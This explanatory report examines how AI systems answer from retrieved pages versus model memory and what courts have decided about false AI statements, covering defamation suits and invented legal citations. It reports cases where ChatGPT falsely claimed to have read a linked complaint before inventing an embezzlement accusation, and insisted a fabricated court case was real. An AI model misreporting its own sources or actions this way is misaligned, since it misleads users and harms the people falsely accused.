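# Should the law require AI answers to disclose whether they drew on retrieved sources or model memory?

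## How does an AI system answer from retrieved pages, and how from memory?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next word. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results all run on such models. The content of their answers can come from model memory or from retrieved sources. Model memory is what the model can produce from its training alone. A retrieved source is a page or document that the system fetches and adds to the model's input before the model writes the answer. Many answers mix the two, and the finished text looks the same either way.

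A source disclosure is any statement to a user, court or regulator about whether an answer drew on retrieved pages or the model's memory. It differs from a label or watermark that marks text as AI-made, which doesn't show where the text's claims came from. Whether the law should require source disclosure depends partly on how these systems work, because that determines what a disclosure could truthfully include.

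### Facts in the parameters

Developers train a model on a very large body of text. The training program has the model predict the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Repeating this many times stores some facts in the parameters, and researchers call these stored facts parametric memory. For example, a trained model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence that much of this memory is in the model's feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a table of keys and values, taking in a pattern that represents a subject and returning an associated attribute.

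The parameters are only partly like a table. They don't record which documents each fact came from, so even a correct fact comes without a reference. They also don't change after training ends, and Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of memory is weak on recent and rare facts.

Weak memory matters more because a model usually writes an answer anyway instead of leaving a gap. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in any source, and the model produces it by the same procedure as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different well-formed dates, all wrong.

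Their explanation starts from a simpler task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it. Any language model can do the sorting: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that, up to small correction terms,

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting.

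So the model will write false statements wherever they are hard to tell from true ones. Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can hardly learn one that appears only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has finished only this first stage of training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

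Later stages of training could teach a model to write "I don't know" instead, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than an admission of ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human graders also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and developers train models toward what graders prefer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, and concludes that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim is to manage and disclose hallucination rather than eliminate it. The paper also cites evidence in the other direction, that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.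 Readers who have only the text do not see those signals.

### From question to cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first searches for documents and then adds them to the model's input before the model writes an answer. The model's parameters don't change. Google, which also calls RAG "grounding", presents it to website owners as a way to make AI answers more accurate and current.

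The model often decides whether to search before answering. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and details of companies or people that may have changed. It answers directly when a request draws on "stable knowledge", such as established facts or basic science. Developers can adjust when Claude searches with their own instructions. OpenAI also leaves the choice to the model in its main interface for developers, but in an older one the model searches every time. An assistant that can search may therefore answer from memory alone, and two products that run on the same model may handle the same question differently.

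If the model searches, it writes the queries itself, and one question can lead to several searches. In Google's example, a user's question about a weedy lawn becomes separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The search engine returns results, and the model may open a page, look for a passage within it, and search again. OpenAI's system logs each search, each opened page and each search within a page. On request, it also supplies the full list of web addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations in the answer.

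The text of the pages then joins the user's question and the developer's instructions in the context window, the text the model works from as it writes. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes in. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs a small program to filter the results, and only what passes the filter goes in. A page that the search finds but the filter removes entirely is not a retrieved source in the sense used here.

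With the passages in place, the model writes its answer word by word, as it would without them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems that finish the answer and then look for documents to match it from systems in which the model writes citation markers along with the text. Only citations written with the text can reflect how the answer came about, and the design does not guarantee that they do.

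Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes links to web content that "supports the information presented". It adds that in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, the models find further supporting pages while they are generating the response. Google is claiming that the linked pages agree with the answer, not necessarily that the models used them to produce it.

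### Why memory stays active

A model always uses its memory, even when it answers from retrieved pages, because the parameters that store this memory also turn the input into an answer. The same numbers that let it process an English sentence about Hungary also link Hungary to Budapest. Each new word depends on both the retrieved passages and the parameters.

Fouilhé and colleagues study what happens when the prompt and the model's memory disagree. Their prompts state, for instance, that London is the capital of Poland and then ask for the capital of Poland. An answer of "London" follows the prompt, and "Warsaw" follows memory. The answer varies with the model, the phrasing of the question and the other text in the prompt, so a retrieved page does not always override memory. An observer can identify the source more easily in these conflicts than when page and memory agree, as they usually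 do, because then the answer is the same either way.

A single sentence can draw on both retrieved pages and memory. In a sample output from Anthropic's documentation, Claude answers a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. It runs one search, finds Shannon's Wikipedia page, and writes that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, with a citation to the page. The cited excerpt includes the date but ends before any birthplace. The birthplace may have come from further down the page or from memory, since Shannon is famous enough to appear many times in any large body of training text. The date may also have come from memory, even though it appears in the excerpt.

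### Three questions a disclosure might answer

The question "Did this answer come from a source?" contains at least three questions, which differ in who can answer them.

Whether a search ran is a fact about the system's operation that the provider can look up. The Shannon sample contains the query, the page's address and a counter showing one search. The user sees only the parts of this record that the product displays. A developer can also set Anthropic's newer tool to leave some of the raw search records out of its response.

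A cited page supports a claim if someone who reads the page would find that it bears the claim out. Anyone with access to the page can check this without knowing anything about the model, though checking takes time and, for a medical or legal document, may take expertise. The check does not establish whether the page is right, so an answer that faithfully repeats a page's error is still fully supported. Researchers have measured how often real citations pass this test.

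Whether a retrieved page caused a claim depends on what happened inside the model. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. They illustrate the last condition with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can produce identical output in two ways. It may take "Berlin" from a retrieved page and cite that page, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory, find a page that agrees, and cite that.

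The second kind of "Berlin" carries what researchers call a post-rationalised citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a model that writes the answer first and then attaches whatever passage looks close enough. Such a citation can look correct. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the mechanism inside one open model and argue that the citation can come from a separate process that runs in parallel to the writing of the answer. They distinguish between whether a source could support a claim (support) and whether it caused the claim (origin). *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "corroborative" for support and "contributive" for origin.

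*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) defines a claim's origin by a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. The tester replaces a fact on the retrieved pages with a false variant and asks the question again. If the new answer contains only the false variant, the claim came from the pages. If it contains only the original fact, the claim came from memory. If it contains both or neither, the origin is undetermined. The test is limited because it records what the model does when page and memory conflict, and they may have agreed in the original answer. If both favored the same word, there may be no clear way to attribute it to one or the other.

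### One answer, four sentences

Suppose a user asks an assistant about Tarnwick Valves, a fictional manufacturer. The system runs a search and places two pages in the context window. One is the company's announcement of its 2025 results, which gives its revenue, mentions that Edith Marlow founded it in Sheffield in 1962, and notes that its Hull plant closed in March 2026. The other is a local newspaper report that safety inspectors visited the Hull plant in January 2026. The assistant writes:

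> Tarnwick Valves had revenue of £41 million in 2025. Edith Marlow founded the company in Sheffield in 1962. Marlow had earlier designed pumps for the Royal Navy. In March 2026 the company closed its Hull plant because safety inspectors had found it dangerous.

The first three sentences link to the results announcement, and the last links to both pages. The revenue figure came from the announcement. The founding date came from memory, though it also appears in the announcement. The detail about the Navy pumps also came from memory, from an old trade magazine in the training data, and appears on neither page. The two events in the last sentence are real, but the model added the "because" that joins them. In fact the inspectors found nothing wrong, and the plant closed because its lease ran out.

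| Sentence | Did a search run? | Do the cited pages support it? | Did the pages cause it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founding | Yes | Yes | No, memory did | Yes |
| Navy pumps | Yes | No | No, memory did | Yes |
| Hull closure | Yes | No | Yes, wrongly joined | No |

The search column has the same entry in every row because a search applies to the whole answer rather than to individual sentences. A notice reading "This answer used web search" would be accurate, but it would cover both a statement recalled from a trade magazine and a damaging falsehood.

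A reader who opens the links can confirm the revenue and the founding date but will find no basis for the other two sentences. This check catches the false sentence about Hull, but it also casts doubt on the sentence about the Navy pumps, which is true. A reader in a hurry could easily miss the Hull error, because one cited page mentions the closure and the other mentions the inspectors, but neither connects the two.

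Sorting the sentences by origin groups them differently. The revenue figure, the best-supported sentence in the answer, falls in the same group as the Hull closure, the only false one. The label "from retrieved sources" would be correct for both, at least as a statement of what produced them. The founding date would need the label "from memory", even though the page linked beside it confirms the date. If someone changed 1962 to 1971 on the announcement and asked again, the answer would still take the revenue figure from the page but would give the founding date as 1962. This matters in practice if the company ever corrects its own history, because the answer might not reflect the correction.

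A reader has the least protection from error in the sentence about the Navy pumps. It is true only because the trade magazine was right and the model's training preserved what the magazine printed. If Marlow had never designed a pump, the model could have written the same sentence just as fluently, and only the last entry in that row would change.

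## What have courts decided about false AI statements that damage reputations?

The false sentence about Tarnwick's Hull plant could lose the company customers, and its two links make it look researched. Real people and companies have sued over similar statements. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six such suits in the United States within two years. Courts have decided only a few of these cases, some at an early stage, and they disagree about how far a general warning or a set of links protects the company whose AI gave the answer.

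In the United States, a person who sues for defamation must generally show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. A private person can often win by proving negligence, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. German law also allows a court to order a defendant to stop making the statement, even if the defendant was not at fault.

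### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun news site and sat on the foundation's board, wanted ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It is one side's brief, but it draws on the chat logs.

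Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into the chat, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then started a new chat and pasted only the complaint's web address. The version he was using had no internet connection, and ChatGPT replied that it could not "read or retrieve any documents". When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologized, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and described a suit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. Riehl asked "can you read this" and pasted the address a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced a paragraph in response.

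Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint did not mention him. ChatGPT had not run a search and no source contained the claim, so the model had produced it from its parameters alone. Its first reply to the link accurately disclosed its source, but the next two gave false disclosures, and nothing on the screen distinguished them from the first. Later in the chat, ChatGPT gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, so its training data could not have included a suit filed in 2023. It then still described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters.

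Riehl knew at once that the summary did not match the complaint he had read, but he testified that for a time he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files closed to the public. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the output that way. ABA Journal reports that Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue. He never published them. The next day, he and Walters entered the exact same prompts, and ChatGPT did not repeat the error.

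Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, ending the case without a trial because the undisputed facts left nothing for a jury to decide. She found that Walters had failed to establish defamatory meaning, fault or damages.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. In the order, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she relied on the cutoff date, Riehl's past experience of "flat-out fictional responses", and OpenAI's repeated warnings. One warning, directly below the text box throughout the chat, read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". She also held that the output could not be defamatory because Riehl, its only reader, had not believed it.

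Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program that it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this rule would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025), Cason found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care because of these efforts and its "robust and recurrent warnings to users". The warnings had also helped OpenAI on the question of what the output meant.

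Walters also counted as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output would probably be false. His claim for damages failed because he conceded that he suffered no harm. He also never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Walters had objected to the weight OpenAI placed on its warnings. In a filing reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared the company to a local gossip who passes on a story while admitting that it may be false. If "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough, he argued, libel law would be very different. Goldman, a law professor with little sympathy for the suit, likewise writes that if such warnings defeat liability, lawsuits of this type are moot. He adds that a company as large as OpenAI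 more or less sets the industry standard against which a court measures it. A commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, is more favorable to the ruling, describing it as an incentive for companies to be open about their products' defects.

The case is weak evidence for any of these predictions because its facts were so favorable to OpenAI. The only reader had the real document, knew the person accused, and did not believe the accusation. Cason did not have to decide whether the same warnings would have protected OpenAI if a stranger had read the claim and acted on it.

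### The Munich judgment

The leading German case began on January 20, 2026, when someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggests the second word. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It falsely linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to other companies. It then listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid being traced, and advised readers on what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text with the further accusation that the publisher billed people based on phone calls that had never taken place.

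In this case the system had searched, and the overview displayed links. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that warned about a different company and mentioned neither publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company or reported the frequent name changes.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2 by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they completed. On February 10 the search still produced much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing, the overviews had changed, and one now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

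In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, Munich's Regional Court I barred Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The main dispute was over whose statements they were. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2018 that a search engine operator has to act only after it receives specific notice of an obvious violation, because it cannot be expected to check the legality of other people's pages before listing them. Google asked for the same treatment, arguing that the overview merely displayed other people's information.

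The Munich judges disagreed, and PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) identifies three of their arguments. They first noted that an ordinary results page shows links and short extracts, whereas the overview answered the question in its own words, under headings that appeared on none of the pages. They also held Google responsible for what the AI produced because Google had introduced it and alone had influence over it and its algorithms.

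The judges gave most weight to the mismatch between the overview and its links, reasoning that statements that appeared in no search result could not be a presentation of search results. They added that if Google had shown only the results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared as evidence of the publishers' conduct, and certainly not as the first source.

Finally, they argued that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the accusations. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, they reasoned, a company could be falsely accused of something that took some work to disprove and have nobody to hold responsible.

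The judges also explained why the reasons for limiting search engines' liability did not apply to Google's overviews. Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting their authors. People also need search results to navigate the internet, but they can manage without a summary above them.

### "Users can check the links"

Google's lawyers argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the overview is based on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI output blindly. On this view, the links show that Google takes no responsibility for the content. LG München I rejected the argument for two reasons. First, the overview was not based only on the linked pages, since its most damaging connection appeared on none of them. Second, a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered through further research that it was false.

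The judges drew on press law for the second point. German courts have long protected people against false headlines, reasoning that many readers see only the front page, and have applied the same rule to short teasers on websites and in apps. An accurate article inside the paper does not make up for a false headline that makes complete sense by itself. The judges found that the overview also made complete sense by itself. It contained no notice that it might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to check it. The judges also saw a tension in Google's position, because an overview that everyone had to verify link by link would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

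The links ended up helping the publishers, because the judges could compare the overview with its supposed sources and see what was missing from them. For most purposes, the case required only this check of whether the sources supported the claims. For the invented phone calls, the judges also concluded that the accusation was recognizably based on the law firm's article about the other company. That made the retrieved page the origin of a claim it did not support, as in the Hull sentence. The judges did not ask where the other unsupported claims had come from, and their reasoning would apply equally whether a false connection came from the model's memory or the model made it while combining pages.

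The judges also ruled against Google on statements that had partial support. Google produced customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, and some statements in the overview, such as the claim that the publishers ignored written inquiries, may have come from such reviews. The judges answered that anonymous reviews do not establish that a complaint is true, and that Google had made the accusations its own by restating them. German law required Google to show that these damaging statements were true, which it had not done. An overview that accurately repeats an unproven accusation can therefore still be unlawful, and checking the overview against its sources would not reveal the problem.

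The judges treated some of the sentences, including the one about dubious practices, as opinion, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. They still prohibited these sentences because the opinions were based on untrue facts. They added that an opinion generated by an algorithm expresses nobody's conviction and mainly serves the operator's business, so it deserves less weight when balanced against the publishers' rights.

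### Where the publishers lost, and what remains open

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a statement that they worked with a particular debt-collection company. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The other concerned a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that sentence. At most, readers might have inferred it, and the court would not issue a ban against Google over readers' own inferences. The publishers had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

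The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. It is an interim injunction, which German courts can grant quickly, without a full trial, on evidence that makes a claim credible, such as a sworn statement. It orders Google to stop and awards no damages. The judges were willing to consider that Google has no duty to check an overview until someone complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had given notice twice. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

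The EU's AI Act played almost no part in the ruling. The judges held that the provisions already in force gave people in the publishers' position only a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, on top of their existing remedies.

Xpert.Digital (2026) quotes a response to the judgment: "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal". The policy tracker entry *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the injunction as in force from May 28, the day of the ruling. A higher court may still decide differently on whose words an AI Overview contains.

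The Hamburg Regional Court faced the problem before Munich did. In September 2025 it issued an injunction against xAI after the company's chatbot, Grok, wrote on X that the campaign group Campact drew much of its funding from taxes. Like the Munich court, it treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own. In the same month the Frankfurt Regional Court refused a doctors' association an injunction over an AI Overview about a surgical procedure. That claim relied on competition law rather than reputation, and it failed because the judges did not find the overview false when read as a whole. They accepted that a false overview could be unlawful in another case.

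### Starbuck and Wolf River

Two American suits against Google have stronger facts than Walters had, though no court has yet made findings of fact in either. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI products made about him between August 14 and October 17 of that year, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He alleges that the products also fabricated sources. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true. It has not yet been established whether the products searched before answering.

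Google asked the court to dismiss the suit before any exchange of evidence, relying heavily on *Walters*. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) denied the request on July 24, 2026. A Delaware judge at this stage must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether success is possible. Cason decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, so Judge Adams found her decision of little help. Part of the Georgia reasoning also did not fit Delaware law, which does not require a plaintiff to show that a reader believed the statement.

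Google argued that its products warn users about errors, so no reasonable person would rely on them. The warnings were neither in Starbuck's complaint nor attached to Google's motion, so Adams declined to treat their contents as established. She could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Google had cited no decision on how a warning affects a claim of deliberate falsehood, which Starbuck alleges.

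Starbuck argues that Google was at fault largely because it had been warned. He had complained publicly to Google executives in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and an employee had corresponded with him about it. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements came after those letters. In Walters's case, by contrast, nobody had told OpenAI about the false claim until he sued. Adams also pointed out that fabricated sources can themselves support a finding of actual malice, as courts have held when human writers invented a story.

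Other parts of the case look weaker. To show that many people had read the false statements, Starbuck relies on a figure of 2,843,917 users, which he got from Google's AI. He also cites a statement the AI generated that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly accuse the product of habitually making things up and then trust it on these points. Adams let both allegations stand because it was at least possible that the AI could track its users and examine its own design, and she added that the parties could test the allegations later. The user figure may not hold up for long, because a language model could easily make it up and Google's records might show how many people actually received an answer.

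Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, claims real losses. PPC Land reports that the contractor's sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the company they had backed out after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such suit existed. The company sued Google in state court in March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company alleges in its complaint that the AI Overviews linked to numerous pages, none of which mentioned a suit by the attorney general.

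If that is right, then as in Munich, a search ran and the links were real, but none of the linked pages contained the accusation. Unlike Riehl, the readers had no complaint to compare with the answer and no friend at the company to call. The company says they believed what they read and took their business elsewhere. A court that decides the case on its merits would have to rule on whether a general warning still counts when readers ignored it. That question did not arise in the Georgia case because Riehl doubted what he read.

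### How warnings fare in each country

The American and German courts differed partly because they applied different tests. Cason considered a reader in Riehl's position, with his experience and knowledge of the real lawsuit, while the Munich judges considered an ordinary, sensible user who reads the overview and moves on. A warning counts for more under Cason's test because the court can consider everything that particular reader knew.

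The cases also differed in whether the plaintiffs had to show fault. In Georgia, the warnings were evidence that OpenAI had been careful, and Walters had no claim without negligence. The Munich publishers wanted only an order to stop, which does not depend on fault, so evidence of Google's care could not have defeated their claim. A German suit for damages would raise the question of fault, and the court did not say how warnings would count there.

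The products also differed in their warnings. Riehl could see a warning throughout the conversation. The Munich overview was labeled as AI-generated, and a three-dot menu gave further information about the source, but the judges found no notice in the overview itself that the content might be unreliable. They therefore did not have to decide what a clear notice would have changed. German courts read a statement in the context its audience can see, so a prominent warning might alter its meaning. But the judges also held that a statement does not become lawful just because readers could have found out it was false, and a notice telling them to check the links would do little more than remind them that they could.

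The Georgia ruling leaves a similar gap, because Cason weighed general and specific information together and her decision does not show whether either would have been enough alone. The general information included the line under the text box, which appeared beside true and false answers alike. The specific information concerned Riehl's question: the program's knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, and Riehl had received a message that the program could not open the link. The specific information is much more useful to a reader because it gives a reason to doubt this answer rather than all answers.

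## What do the penalties for invented legal citations show?

Courts have far more experience with false AI statements in legal filings than with AI defamation. Lawyers cite earlier decisions, statutes and official guidelines, which a judge can look up. When an AI tool invents a decision or misreports a real one, checking the citation usually reveals the error. Courts hold the person who filed the document responsible, and the company that made the tool is normally not a party to the case.

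### Invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted court decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before.

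In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed lawyer Steven Schwartz's chat with ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked for an argument and received one without any case law. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made cases up. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish", but the fake opinion carried the names of three real appeals judges and the docket number of a different case.

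Schwartz testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". When he could not find *Varghese* himself, he assumed ChatGPT had found it somewhere he could not reach. Riehl made a similar guess in the *Walters* case, wondering whether ChatGPT had drawn on files closed to the public. After Avianca reported that it could not locate the decisions, Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant legal research services.

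Castel found that Schwartz and a colleague had acted in bad faith, and he fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions. Much of the penalty was for standing by the invented cases. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first raised it.

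Schwartz was mistaken about where the text came from, so a notice that ChatGPT had searched nothing would have directly contradicted his belief. But it might not have stopped him, because he cited the case even after his own search for it failed, and that was a stronger warning than a notice.

### Real authorities and false quotations in Farris

*United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on April 3, 2026, involved a tool made for lawyers. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing an increase in his sentence for a leadership role. His publicly funded lawyer, Steven Howe, filed a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform of Thomson Reuters's Westlaw.

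The brief contained three quotations that the judges could not find in the cited authorities, which were all real, and they found nothing similar in any other relevant source. The brief also misstated what the Sixth Circuit decided in two cases. It described *Washington* as reversing a leadership increase that the court had upheld. It described *Anthony* as removing an increase because the defendant had not directed anyone, but he had conceded directing others and won on a point about counting that had no bearing on Farris.

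Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and followed the same process for a second brief. He admitted that the false quotations came from the AI and that he had not properly verified its draft.

The judges refused to pay Howe for his work on the appeal. They referred him to the circuit's chief judge for possible discipline and sent copies of the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. In a separate order they removed him from the case, locked his briefs and had the clerk appoint a new lawyer. Farris, who had no part in the errors, had to wait longer for his appeal. The judges also warned that lawyers need to know how a tool can introduce errors, "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

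The opinion does not establish what CoCounsel retrieved or how the errors arose. The system may have given the model the *Washington* decision, which the model then misread, or the model may have described the case from memory. The judges asked Howe who wrote the briefs, whether he had used AI and how he had checked the citations. They did not ask what the tool had looked up and did not need to, because they penalized him for failing to check.

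The two cases call for different checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that shows whether a cited case exists. The tool would have exposed *Varghese*, but all of Howe's authorities would have passed. Comparing each quotation with its source would have caught the three false ones, but catching the misstated holdings required reading the decisions.

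### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Six weeks earlier it had held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American.

Most entries in Charlotin's database are decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had invented. A few are decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out fake citations with no link to AI, and mere accusations by an opponent. He also can't count errors that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but didn't mention. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain. Since an invented case is easier to notice than a misreported one, the database probably undercounts errors like Howe's more than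 errors like Schwartz's.

The list also covers more than punished lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the American entries in October. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of them, and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and where an entry gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000. Penalties also vary by judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of bad citations.

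The database provides little evidence on whether errors come from retrieved pages or from the model's memory, because courts seldom record even the name of the tool. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. Knowing the tool's name isn't enough to identify the source of an error, since many assistants can answer with or without a search. In Britain, a prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search.

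The number of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall probably reflects delay in recording cases. The total rose by 150 between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases are listed for the fourth quarter to that point, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier periods. The recent figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

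None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Legal research companies had advertised retrieval as the solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A team at Stanford and Yale tried to measure an error rate directly by testing three such products and, for comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025).

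The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not choose questions after seeing the answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular place or time, such as whether a later decision had overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, like who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on about 85% of them.

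Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key claim. This definition covers more than invented cases. The Tarnwick sentence about Navy pumps would count, because it is true but the linked page does not mention it. The founding date would pass, even though it came from memory, because the page confirms it. The test therefore measured whether claims were true and supported, not whether they came from retrieved sources or memory. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did answers that gave no citation for a correct claim.

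| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Many of their errors resembled Howe's. Westlaw's product cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. In another answer, it presented a defendant's statement as the court's ruling. When asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real opinion by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was free of hallucination under a narrow definition of the term.

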